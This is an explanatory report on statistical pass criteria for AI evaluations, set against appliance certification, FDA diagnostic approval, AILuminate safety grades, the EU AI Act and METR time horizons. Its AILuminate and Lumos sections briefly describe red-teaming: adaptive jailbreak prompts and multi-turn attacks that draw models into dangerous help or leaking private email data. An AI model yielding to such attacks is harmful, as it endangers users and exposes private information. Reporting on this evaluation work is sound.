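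The simple formula for the design effect predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 2.8, but the measured factor was 3.5. The 100-template test draws on a large share of all the templates, which makes its scores steadier than the formula assumes. Once Qiu corrected for this, the prediction matched the measurement. Clustering has a much milder effect on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. On that benchmark, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random.

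### The benchmark and the tasks it stands for

How much the choice of tasks matters depends on what the requirement covers. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The best estimates of the two may be almost the same, but generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of the possible questions.

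Suppose an agent scores 80% on the 100 tasks with five runs each, and the pass threshold is 75%. The lower 95% confidence bound is about 78% if the requirement covers only those 100 tasks, so the agent passes, but 74.6% if it covers all tasks of that kind, so the agent fails. Treating the 500 runs as independent would give a bound of 77%, which is too low for the 100 tasks alone and too high for all tasks of that kind. Product requirements nearly always concern new tasks, so generalized accuracy is usually the right quantity for a pass criterion.

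NIST analysed the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model. On these data, this method gave accuracy estimates similar to those from ordinary averaging, with narrower confidence intervals, but it requires more assumptions.

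The technique also shows where further runs would help. The models averaged about 83% on each of two groups of questions in the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one on reading simple tables and one on judging logical arguments. On the table questions, a model's results tended to stay the same when it answered the same question again, but varied more between questions. The logic questions showed the opposite pattern. Repeating questions would therefore add more information about logic than about tables, for which an evaluator would do better to write new questions.

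### Error bars on small tests

Most evaluators who report a confidence interval assume a bell curve and use the average plus or minus about two standard errors. The central limit theorem justifies this for large numbers of independent results. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the method on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions, for which they knew the true success rates. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

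That shortfall is an average over all success rates from 0 to 100%, and the approximation is poor near the top of the range, where pass criteria often sit. After 58 successes in 59 runs, the bell curve gives a lower bound of 95.5%, so the agent passes a requirement of 95%, although the exact bound is 92.2%. An agent with a true rate of 95% would pass this test 20% of the time, four times as often as the stated confidence implies. The problem is worse when every run succeeds, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the lower bound is 100%, even after a single run.

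Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives whose coverage stayed close to 95% in their simulations: the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. They advise against the exact Clopper-Pearson interval because it is wider than necessary on average. For a pass criterion, though, the average matters less than how often an agent exactly at the requirement would pass. With a one-sided 95% bound and a requirement of 95%, an agent needs 52 flawless runs to pass under the Wilson formula, 58 under the Bayesian one and 59 under the exact one. An agent whose true success rate is exactly 95% has a 6.9% chance of completing 52 runs without a failure and a 5.1% chance of completing 58, so an evaluator who has promised a false acceptance rate of at most 5% needs the exact bound.

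Small tests with clustered tasks combine both problems, and the usual remedies need more tasks than such tests contain. One remedy, calculating the standard error from whole clusters of related questions, still gave intervals that were too narrow in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, where only a Bayesian model of the clusters worked at every size. Another, a bootstrap that redraws whole tasks or templates instead of single results, was reliable in simulations by Gan and colleagues with as few as 20 tasks. In Qiu's data, the bootstrap's intervals contained the true score 93% of the time with 20 templates, 85% with ten, and never when all the tasks came from a single software project, since there was nothing left to redraw.

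Qiu takes the correlation from earlier evaluations. On SWE-bench Verified, the published results of three other systems were enough to predict the spread for a typical new one. For first-attempt success, intervals widened in this way contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time on both benchmarks. For success in at least one of 16 attempts, they contained it too rarely (76% of the time with ten templates), so an evaluator whose criterion uses repeated attempts cannot yet rely on this correction.

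## How product certification chooses between an average and a limit

Regulators of household appliances also judge products from a few measurements, and their rules specify both which statistic to use and who bears the risk that the sample is misleading. In the United States, the federal limit on a refrigerator's energy use applies to the average of all units of a model. For radio interference, the international committee CISPR sets limits that at least 80% of an appliance's units must meet.

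Each statistic fits the harm in question. If one refrigerator uses more electricity than its model's average and another uses correspondingly less, the country's total consumption is unchanged. But if an electric drill interferes with a neighbour's radio, the neighbour is not helped by other drills of the same type causing less interference.

### Declaring a refrigerator's energy use

American manufacturers certify their own products. Before selling a refrigerator model, a manufacturer tests a random sample of at least two units and declares the model's annual energy use to the Department of Energy. The declared figure must not exceed the federal maximum for that kind of refrigerator. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification, Compliance, and Enforcement for Consumer Products and Commercial and Industrial Equipment* (2011), as it stood in August 2026, the figure must also be at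 least as high as the larger of two numbers:

- the mean of the sample
- the upper 95% confidence limit for the true mean, divided by 1.10.

The confidence limit is the sample mean plus t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of units and t is a multiplier that grows as samples get smaller. For four units, t is 2.353. If the four average 400 kWh with a standard deviation of 20, the confidence limit is about 424, and dividing it by 1.10 gives 385. The mean is higher, so the manufacturer must declare at least 400. With a standard deviation of 80, the confidence limit is 494, and dividing it by 1.10 gives 449. This is higher than the mean, so the manufacturer must declare at least 449. For four units averaging 400, the confidence limit determines the minimum declared value once the standard deviation exceeds 34.

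Smaller samples make it far more likely that the declared figure must exceed the average. Two units that use 390 and 410 kWh average 400, but t is 6.314 for a sample of two, so the lowest figure the manufacturer may declare is 421. If testing two more units didn't change the mean or standard deviation, the minimum would drop to 400. The rule for room air conditioners is stricter, with a 97.5% confidence limit and a divisor of 1.05. Four air conditioners with a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 20 would need a declared figure of at least 411.

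The Department of Energy's *Guidance Concerning Applicable Sampling Plan for Certification of Consumer Products* describes the required number as the average or the limit, whichever is more favourable to consumers. Manufacturers may declare a worse figure than the tests require, and lamp makers worried that the Department might treat this as misrepresentation. In the rule that created the present system, the Department of Energy (2011) replied that a conservative rating is not a misrepresentation.

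A product model whose true average equals a federal maximum of 400 kWh is compliant, but it often fails at this stage. If the manufacturer tests four units, the model fails about half the time when the standard deviation is 20 kWh and about 81% of the time when it is 80 kWh. To pass 95% of the time with a standard deviation of 20 kWh, the model must have a true average of no more than about 384 kWh, which is 4% below the maximum.

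So before sale, uncertainty counts against the manufacturer only when the units differ a lot or the sample is very small. When a product's units are consistent, the divisor of 1.10 offsets the uncertainty, so the rule uses the point estimate, and the manufacturer and the public share the risk. Without the divisor, the manufacturer in the first example would have to declare 424 instead of 400.

### Testing the same model after sale

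The Department can later take units from shops, distributors or the factory and test them itself. For most consumer products, its enforcement plan has three steps:

1. The Department tests at least four units and calculates an allowance of t × s/√n. Here t is 3.182 for four units, so a standard deviation of 20 gives an allowance of 32 kWh. With a maximum of 400, the model fails if the mean is above 432 and passes if it is 368 or less.
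2. If the mean lies in between, the Department tests more units until the allowance is no more than 5% of the maximum. In this example that takes seven more units, for a total of 11. The total may never exceed 21.
3. The model fails if the combined mean exceeds the maximum by more than the new allowance or by more than 5%, whichever is smaller. Here it fails above 419.

Under the regulation, a model exactly at the maximum has an estimated 97.5% chance of passing. The cap of 21 units lowers that chance for models whose units vary widely. With a standard deviation of 80, the Department would need about 160 units to reach the intended precision. With only 21, a model exactly at the maximum would fail roughly one time in seven.

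ENERGY STAR, a voluntary label for efficient products, has a similar check. Under the EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing for Certification Bodies* (2024), if a model qualified for the label through tests of several samples, the tester obtains four units and measures one. The model passes if that unit meets the specification or misses it by less than 5%. Otherwise the tester measures the other three and compares the mean of all four with the specification plus an allowance of at most 5%.

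The table shows how the two stages would treat the same four refrigerators, which average 400 kWh. It leaves out the check on the first unit.

| Standard deviation | Lowest maximum the manufacturer could certify | Lowest maximum the model could pass in verification |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 392 |
| 20 | 400 | 381 |
| 80 | 449 | 381 |

More scatter makes certification harder but verification easier, until the allowance reaches 5%. A model with a standard deviation of 20 and a true average at the specification fails verification only about 2% of the time. But a model that uses 5% more than the specification passes about 65% of the time, mostly because one unit that happens to test well is enough.

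The EPA says it wants all units of a labelled model to meet the specification, but a test of the average cannot show that they do. Some products are judged on individual units. A computer display or printer that needs several tests must meet the ENERGY STAR specification in every one. For uninterruptible power supplies, which keep computers running in a power cut, the Department can test just one unit under its enforcement plan, and the model fails if any tested unit misses the requirement.

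### The 80/80 rule for radio interference

The *Specification for radio disturbance and immunity measuring apparatus and methods* (2007), from the International Special Committee on Radio Interference (CISPR), requires at least 80% of the units of a mass-produced appliance to comply with the limit, shown with at least 80% confidence. This is a tail criterion with a rather large tail, since up to one unit in five may exceed the limit.

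One way to show compliance is to measure the emissions of at least five units in decibels and check that

mean + k × standard deviation ≤ limit

The factor k is 1.52 for five units and 1.20 for twelve. If the evaluator knew the true mean and standard deviation, k would be 0.84, because 80% of a bell curve lies below the point 0.84 standard deviations above its mean. The amount above 0.84 allows for the small sample. With a limit of 50 decibels and a measured standard deviation of 3, five units must average 45.4 decibels or less, while twelve may average up to 46.4.

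This method can fail a type of appliance for having some very quiet units. Five units that measure 1, 1, 2, 10 and 12 decibels below the limit have a mean of 5.2 below and a standard deviation of 5.4, so the type fails by about 3 decibels. If the two quietest units had been only 2 decibels below the limit, the type would have passed. SIST's *Electromagnetic compatibility* (2022), a European standard based on CISPR's report, covers one cause of such failures. If every unit is below the limit and only the spread causes the failure, the tester must check whether the spread comes from the way the test divides up the radio frequencies and, if so, use another method.

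That method counts the units above the limit. It allows none in a sample of seven, one in 14, two in 20, three in 26 or four in 32. By the same calculation as for the 59-run test, if exactly 80% of a type's units comply, the type has a 21% chance (0.8⁷) of passing the seven-unit test. The confidence is therefore 79%, just short of the nominal 80%. The table gives the probability that a type fails.

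| True share of compliant units | 7 units, none above the limit | 14 units, up to 1 | 20 units, up to 2 | 32 units, up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79% | 80% | 79% | 80% |
| 90% | 52% | 42% | 32% | 21% |
| 95% | 30% | 15% | 8% | 2% |
| 99% | 7% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

A type with 95% compliant units far exceeds the rule's requirement but fails the seven-unit test 30% of the time. CISPR acknowledges that the rule protects consumers but gives manufacturers hardly any information about their chance of passing. In an annex added to the report, CISPR (2006) calculates that a type with exactly 80% compliant units would have to lower its emissions by 1.33 standard deviations to pass the seven-unit test nine times in ten, which would make 98.5% of its units compliant.

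In practice the rule is often milder. The European standard lets a manufacturer whose sample fails test a second one and combine the results. If the first seven units include one failure and the next seven include none, the type passes with one failure in 14. With this second sample, a type with 95% compliant units fails 12% of the time instead of 30%, but a type with only 80% compliant units passes 29% of the time instead of 21%, so the real confidence falls to 71%.

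Manufacturers may also test a single unit "for simplicity's sake". If only half the units of a product type comply, the type passes a single-unit test half the time, compared with less than 1% of the time when seven units are tested. When only one unit is tested, CISPR considers further tests from time to time necessary, while the European standard only recommends them.

The European Commission has also resisted the 80/80 rule. According to *Electromagnetic compatibility* (2021), a draft European standard from the electrical standards committee CENELEC, the Commission did not want to list standards under its directives on radio equipment and electromagnetic compatibility if they referred to the rule. CENELEC planned to move the rule from the product standards into a separate, unlisted document. The draft does not give the Commission's reason, but a plausible one is that the rule allows a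 fifth of units to exceed the limit, while the law applies to every unit sold.

### Who bears the doubt before and after sale

Under the American rules, four refrigerators that use too much energy to be certified can still pass a later check against the same maximum. Without this allowance, a model whose true average was exactly at the maximum would fail half of all later tests, and enforcement would overturn many sound certificates.

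CISPR's rule has no such allowance. A manufacturer whose sample only just met the rule has a 50% chance of passing a later market test of the same kind. CISPR's annex therefore helps manufacturers choose a safety margin. In one example, a single prototype measures 4.5 decibels below the limit, and the manufacturer knows from similar products that the standard deviation is about 2 decibels. The product type then has a 75% to 80% chance of passing a later test of seven units. In another example, the limit is 50 decibels, the standard deviation is 3 and the manufacturer has tested five units. For a 90% chance of passing, the noisiest of the five should be below 46 decibels. CISPR does not allow outside testers to use these margins as a pass criterion.

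The consequences of a mistake also differ before and after sale. A manufacturer who cannot yet certify a refrigerator can test more units, improve the design or declare a higher figure if the maximum allows it. Counting uncertainty against the manufacturer at this point gives it a reason to collect better evidence. After sale, a finding of non-compliance obliges the manufacturer to stop selling the model immediately, and the Department refused an industry association's request for a grace period. The Department also pays for enforcement tests, so the manufacturer cannot reduce the uncertainty by paying for more of them. CISPR protects manufacturers from hasty decisions in a different way, by requiring tests on an adequate sample before anyone considers withdrawing an approval.

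A lenient check after sale is only safe if manufacturers do not design their products to meet only that check. The Department found that some were using the enforcement plan to certify their products, which its guidance forbids. That plan would have let them certify a model whose sample averaged up to 5% above the maximum. Regulators need the lenient check because they would often reject compliant models if they applied the strict pre-sale rule again on a retest. The strict rule is still needed before sale, since manufacturers could otherwise treat the allowance as part of the limit.

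The arrangement still relies heavily on the first test. Several companies and environmental groups asked the Department to require new tests every year, but it decided that the burden would probably outweigh the benefit. Manufacturers file a report every year, but they can resubmit the original results for an unchanged model.

### Why runs of an AI system are not like units of an appliance

Two refrigerators of the same model differ because of small variations in manufacturing, and those differences last for years. Copies of an AI model are identical, but their results vary because users give them different inputs and because the model's output is usually partly random.

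An 80% pass rate affects users of AI agents differently from buyers of appliances. If 80% of the units of an appliance comply, one buyer in five gets a unit that does not. If an AI agent succeeds in 80% of its runs and the failures are random, every regular user will eventually see failures, and 89% of users will have seen at least one after ten runs. Averages also suit AI agents less well, because a very good answer to one customer does not make up for a wrong answer to another, whereas the energy saved by an economical refrigerator can offset the extra energy used by a wasteful one.

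Sampling is also harder for AI agents. A regulator can draw seven drills at random from a warehouse and test them under a prescribed procedure. An evaluator can't sample an agent's future tasks this way, and must first decide which tasks count and how often each kind occurs.

The appliance model fits better when failures are concentrated among certain users. If an agent handles English invoices well and Finnish ones badly, a Finnish company is much like the buyer of a faulty drill. An evaluator could then treat each customer as a unit, draw seven customers at random and pass the agent only if it does well enough for all of them. A pass would show with about 80% confidence, by the 80/80 arithmetic, that the agent serves at least 80% of customers adequately, provided the evaluator ran enough tasks per customer to be sure of each result.

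## Pass criteria in certification and approval schemes for AI systems

Medical regulators can test a diagnostic AI system on ordinary patients in ordinary clinics, so they have much less difficulty deciding which tasks count. Their criteria, like the rules for refrigerators, set a minimum average that a sample must confirm. Certifiers of general-purpose models and drafters of AI law don't have typical cases so readily available, and they have chosen their limits in quite different ways.

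### The performance goal for an eye-screening system

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can lead to blindness. It was the first AI system the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months.

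*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind the decision. Ten primary care sites enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Clinic staff with four hours of training took the retinal photographs for IDx-DR. Expert photographers took separate, wider-field images for an independent reading centre, whose grades served as the reference standard. Of the 819 people with usable results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy.

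The trial's two main statistics were sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system refers, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. IDx-DR referred 173 of the 198 people with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it.

| | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 85% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 82.5% |

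The raw specificity was 89.5%. The higher figure corrects for the researchers recruiting extra people who were more likely to have the disease.

Both estimates exceed their endpoints, but the interval for sensitivity extends well below 85%, so the trial did not show with 95% confidence that the true sensitivity is at least 85%. The trial was not required to show this. Trials of this kind usually have a null value, often called the performance goal, which is the level the trial must rule out. They also have a design value, which is the level the planners expect the device to reach and use to calculate how many patients they need.

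A check on missing data shows that the null value for sensitivity was much lower than 85%. Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that IDx-DR had been wrong about all forty people without a complete grade from the reading centre, which lowered its sensitivity to 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%. They report that even this result ruled out the performance they had defined as inferior, so the null value cannot have been above 76.7%.

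If the null value was 75% and the lower end of the 95% interval had to exceed it, a device would have to find at least 161 of the 198 cases (81.3%), by an exact calculation. With a null value of 85%, it would have to find at least 179 (90.4%), and IDx-DR would have failed.

| True sensitivity | Chance of passing if the null value is 75% | Chance of passing if the null value is 85% |
|---|---|---|
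| 75% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 36% | under 0.1% |
| 85% | 94% | 2% |
| 87% | 99% | 9% |
| 93% | over 99.9% | 94% |

A device with a true sensitivity of 80% meets a 75% requirement, yet it fails almost two trials in three. To pass reliably with 198 cases, its true sensitivity must be about ten percentage points above the goal. A developer who aims for 75% will therefore probably fail, and a patient who takes 75% as the typical performance of approved devices will underestimate most of them.

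The result also depends on which patients the trial counts. IDx-DR rejected the photographs of 33 people as too poor to judge, and ten of those people had the disease. The main analysis leaves out all 33. Counting the ten as missed cases would lower the sensitivity to 173 out of 208, or 83.2%, which is below the endpoint. Leaving them out is reasonable if clinics send such patients to a specialist anyway, but not if clinics send them home.

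Sensitivity is an average over patients, so a missed mild case counts the same as a missed severe one. Abràmoff and colleagues therefore also report the result for people whose retinopathy threatened their sight. IDx-DR detected 37 of these 38 cases (97.4%), so most of its misses were less urgent. With so few cases, the confidence interval runs from 86.2% to 99.9%. Showing with 95% confidence that sensitivity for these cases was at least 95% would have required a far larger trial.

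The test setting mattered more than any of these choices. An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference to the trial's better reference photographs, the clinic staff's less expert photography and a less selective choice of patients. With a pass threshold of 90%, the system would have passed in the laboratory and failed in the clinics. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* correspondingly restricts the approval of IDx-DR to adults with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one model of camera.

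Later devices for the same purpose have had to meet different thresholds. Innolitics (2022), a third-party summary of FDA records, lists a sensitivity above 82% and a specificity above 87% as the acceptance criteria for AEYE-DS, which the FDA cleared in November 2022. It reports results of 93.0% and 91.4%, respectively, from a study of 531 people. IDx-DR's estimates would also exceed both thresholds, but the lower end of its interval for sensitivity, 81.8%, would fall just below the 82% threshold. Whether IDx-DR would have passed therefore depends on the decision rule as well as the two percentages. The evidence for AEYE-DS has since grown to three pivotal studies with more than 1,200 patients, described in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* by Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), a team that includes the maker's staff.

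### Safety grades relative to other models

A chatbot has no single medical task, and there is no agreed limit on how often it may give a harmful answer. The industry association MLCommons therefore compares chatbots with one another. Its AILuminate benchmark sends a chatbot 12,000 unpublished prompts that try to elicit dangerous or otherwise unacceptable answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. The statistic is the percentage of answers that a group of specialized language models judges to violate the benchmark's rules.

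*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) explains how this percentage becomes a grade. Only the top grade has a fixed limit. The others depend on a reference score, which is the second-best score among "accessible" models, meaning models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. At least two accessible models therefore always earn "Good" or better. The last column of the table shows the boundaries for a reference score of 1%.

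| Grade | Boundary | Violating answers out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | at most 0.1% of answers | 0 to 12 |
| Very Good | at most 0.5 times the reference | 13 to 60 |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | 61 to 179 |
| Fair | from 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference | 180 to 359 |
| Poor | at least 3 times the reference | 360 or more |

The boundaries for "Good" resemble the typical value on a data sheet, since they describe what current products achieve. MLCommons describes the grade as a competitive level of safety given the present state of the art. The band is wide enough that an exact copy of the reference model would almost never miss the grade, whereas a cutoff at the typical value would fail about half of such copies.

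"Excellent" works like a tail limit because it requires at least 99.9% of answers to be acceptable, regardless of how other models perform. No tested system came close to this level when Ghosh and colleagues published the scale, and they set it there to encourage progress. The relative boundaries can also require a high share of acceptable answers (98.5% for "Good" in the example), but that share changes with the reference. If the reference's violation rate fell from 1% to 0.4%, a chatbot with 0.8% violations would drop from "Good" to "Fair" without having changed. Ghosh and colleagues welcome this effect because it raises expectations over time. But it is a weakness for a company that needs to know whether a chatbot is safe enough for its customers, as it is with any limit set relative to competitors.

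The fixed and relative boundaries will also conflict if models improve enough. Once the reference's violation rate falls below 0.2%, half of it is less than 0.1%, and "Very Good" becomes harder to reach than "Excellent". If the reference rate were 0.05%, a chatbot with 0.1% violations would qualify as "Fair", because its rate is twice the reference, and also as "Excellent".

The grades follow a point-estimate rule. If the prompts are independent and the judging is perfect, a chatbot with a true violation rate of exactly 0.1% misses "Excellent" 42% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.15% gets it 9% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%, MLCommons would have to allow at most six violations instead of 12. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.05% would then miss "Excellent" 39% of the time.

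AILuminate also grades each hazard category separately, but these grades are much less certain. If the categories are equally large, each has 1,000 prompts, and "Excellent" allows one violation. A chatbot with three times the permitted rate would still get that grade about one time in five. Even a result of no violations in 1,000 prompts could not show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%, which would take 2,995 prompts without a violation. The separate grades are still useful because the overall grade is an average. With a reference of 1%, a chatbot with 120 violations, all about self-harm, would be "Good" overall even though it answered 12% of the self-harm prompts unacceptably.

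Ghosh and colleagues consider errors by the judging models a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of prompts. They designed the judges to miss as few violations as possible, so the judges wrongly flag many acceptable answers. They argue that this matters less for the relative grades because the reference score contains the same bias, but this corrects the error only partly. If the judges missed no violations but wrongly flagged 0.5% of acceptable answers, a reference with a true violation rate of 1% would score about 1.5%, and a chatbot with a true rate of 1.6% would score about 2.1%. The ratio would shrink from 1.6 to 1.4, raising the chatbot's grade from "Fair" to "Good". A chatbot with a true rate of 0.4% would drop from "Very Good" to "Good", and even a perfect one would score 0.5% and miss "Excellent". Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty range for a single result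 can span several grades.

An AILuminate grade covers single questions from ordinary users, and the paper warns that an expert who adapted attacks to a specific model would obtain many more violations. In one of the paper's exploratory studies, the company PRISM Eval used an automatic method to raise its prompts' success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. MLCommons has since released a draft benchmark that measures how much a model's safety deteriorates under such attacks.

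### An accuracy requirement without a number

The European Union's AI Act lets providers choose both the statistic and the threshold for testing high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices or law enforcement. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". Article 9 requires providers to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the providers have defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. Neither article specifies a figure or a confidence level. In *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, which analyses the draft law, Schuett (2022) describes Article 9 as a backup. The drafters assumed that some risks would remain even in systems that met the other requirements, and providers must reduce those risks to an acceptable level too.

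In the Act, "accuracy" means how well a system does its job, not only its share of correct answers. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* illustrates the difference with a melanoma detection app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. If two moles in 1,000 are malignant, a program that classifies every mole as harmless is also 99.8% accurate, even though it detects no melanomas and so has a sensitivity of zero. A suitable threshold also depends on the system's role. An app that replaces check-ups by a dermatologist should arguably outperform dermatologists, while a less accurate one may be good enough to supplement visits to a general practitioner.

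The Act requires providers to document which metrics they used, why these are appropriate, and how accurate the system is overall and for specific groups of people. In most cases providers may assess their own compliance, which gives them control over both the requirement and the decision rule. For example, a system with IDx-DR's results would pass if its provider required a lower confidence bound of 80% for sensitivity, but fail if the provider required 85%. Both choices are defensible, and the Act does not specify a number. The false rejection rate therefore has no definite value, since it depends on a requirement that each provider sets.

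European standards could narrow this freedom, because a system that follows an officially listed standard is presumed to comply. In January 2026, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still drafting the standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* expects it to explain how to select, measure and document metrics but not to set an acceptable level, since standards bodies usually avoid such value judgements and the uses of AI vary so much. The paper regards the open wording as necessary for the same reason. A single threshold for both melanoma detection and fraud detection would make little sense, but this does not rule out a separate threshold for each.

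According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law has postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

### Certifying an upper bound on the failure rate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations the system must withstand, such as glare on a camera lens. The developer would then have to show that a statistical upper confidence bound on the failure rate does not exceed that probability. Uncertainty about the failure rate would therefore count against the developer. The proposal's main strength is that society decides how much risk to accept before anyone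 knows how a particular product performs.

For the measurement, Levy and Perl rely on two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA, which need no access to the inside of a neural network. RoMA examines one input at a time:

1. It takes an input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and creates many slightly altered copies.
2. It records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy.
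3. It checks whether these values follow a bell curve. If they do not, it transforms them mathematically and checks again.
4. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how often an alteration would lead to a wrong answer.

The second method, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of inputs from one category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of values between fixed limits.

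The paper shows how the scheme would apply to an automatic emergency brake but reports no measured failure rates. The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from earlier experiments. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 300 neurons, its estimates were within 1% of an exact method's results. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In a test with random typing errors, RoMA estimated robustness rates of 94.44% and 93.94%, compared with true rates of 94.61% and 93.84%.

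These results are encouraging for failure rates of several percent, but the brake example uses a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours, taken from aviation. An error of a tenth of a percentage point is a million times larger than one in a billion. A failure that rare lies about six standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, and a test on a sample of ordinary size cannot show that real values follow the curve that far out. The limit also applies to an hour of driving, while gRoMA estimates a probability per altered image, so the authority would need to know how many such images the brake processes in an hour.

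The margin for sampling error makes such a strict limit unreachable. Reducing that margin to one in a billion with 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images under Hoeffding's inequality, even if none of them reveals any risk of failure. At a million images per second, testing would take more than 70,000 years. Counting failures instead would take 4.6 billion independent trials with no failures.

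Even for ordinary limits, many compliant systems would fail a test based on Hoeffding's inequality. To show a success rate of 95% with 95% confidence, a system needs 59 flawless runs under the exact method and 600 under Hoeffding's inequality. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would complete 600 flawless runs only 0.2% of the time, so it would almost always fail the Hoeffding test. The exact method allows 20 failures in 600 runs, so the same agent would pass practically every time. Levy and Perl concede that their bound is conservative and could force developers to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. When each run is scored only as a success or a failure, an authority could avoid most of these wrongful rejections by choosing the exact method.

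More fundamentally, the certificate covers only the kinds of input that the authority specified and the developer sampled. It gives no assurance about a snowstorm if the specification lists only glare, scratches and sensor noise. Random sampling can also miss a narrow set of inputs on which the network fails badly, as the paper acknowledges. gRoMA starts only from images that the network already classifies correctly, so a brake that overlooks 5% of pedestrians in perfect conditions could still get a good score. Because the result only bounds how often small disturbances spoil a correct answer, an authority would need a separate requirement for accuracy on the undisturbed images.

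The input range can also be adjusted. If the values do not follow a bell curve, Levy and Perl suggest redefining the range until they do. With language models, for instance, random typing errors often break this assumption, but replacing words with similar ones usually does not. Limiting the range to word replacements would therefore usually make the calculation valid, but users will still make typing errors. An authority that fixed the range in advance would have to refuse such changes or issue a certificate stating that it excludes typing errors.

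Levy and Perl also claim that a repeat test with the same limit and range either confirms or defeats a certificate. This is too strong because, as with appliances, a system that only just passed would fail an identical second test about half the time. To withdraw a certificate fairly, an authority would need evidence that the rate exceeds the limit, so it would have to compare the lower bound with the limit.

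### Statistical certificates for language models

Other researchers certify language models without assuming a bell curve. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language in which an evaluator describes a population of prompts and the behaviour the model should show. The program draws prompts independently from this population, has an automatic judge mark each response as acceptable or not, and calculates an exact confidence interval for the share of acceptable responses.

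One of their examples concerns conversations that try to draw a model into giving dangerous help. The evaluator links harmful questions with related meanings in a network, and the program picks a random path of three questions through it. The model succeeds only if all three answers are safe. Scoring whole conversations instead of single answers makes the criterion stricter. If each answer were safe 99% of the time, independently of the others, only about 97% of conversations would succeed.

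*Lumos* is more careful about independence than most benchmarks. Every run must start afresh, and the judge may not remember earlier answers or change during the test. The evaluator also states the population of prompts explicitly, so a critic can see what a certificate covers. The guarantee still applies only to that population, and any mistakes by the judge carry over into it.

The paper's most striking results establish failure rather than compliance. In simulated driving scenes with a right turn in the rain, the model Qwen-VL gave safe responses at most 10% of the time, with high confidence. The language model Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under hostile prompts, with 95% confidence. An authority would need bounds like these, which establish failure, to withdraw a certificate. If the requirement were 99% safe responses, sampling error could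 not plausibly account for Qwen-VL's shortfall.

Proving compliance takes more evidence. *Lumos* gives a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side. For the interval's lower end to reach 99%, a model needs 368 responses, all of them safe, compared with 299 under a one-sided 95% bound. A model that responds unsafely 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the rate allowed, would still fail the 368-response test 31% of the time.

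## The success rate behind claims about what AI agents can do

The certificates in *Lumos* include a success rate, but people often omit it when they repeat claims about AI agents. For example, the claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can do software tasks of about five hours is based on the time horizon, a measure that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published since 2025. On this measure, the model needs to succeed only half the time.

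### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task at which a model should succeed with a given probability. "Length" means the time a human expert needs. The agents themselves are usually several times faster, so a horizon of five hours does not mean that an agent works alone for five hours. The calculation has four steps:

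1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. For tasks without a reliable human time, METR uses an estimate.
2. The agent attempts each of about 230 tasks, usually six or eight times. Most of the tasks concern software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
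3. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results of each model:

   probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task length, and the fit determines h and β.
4. METR finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

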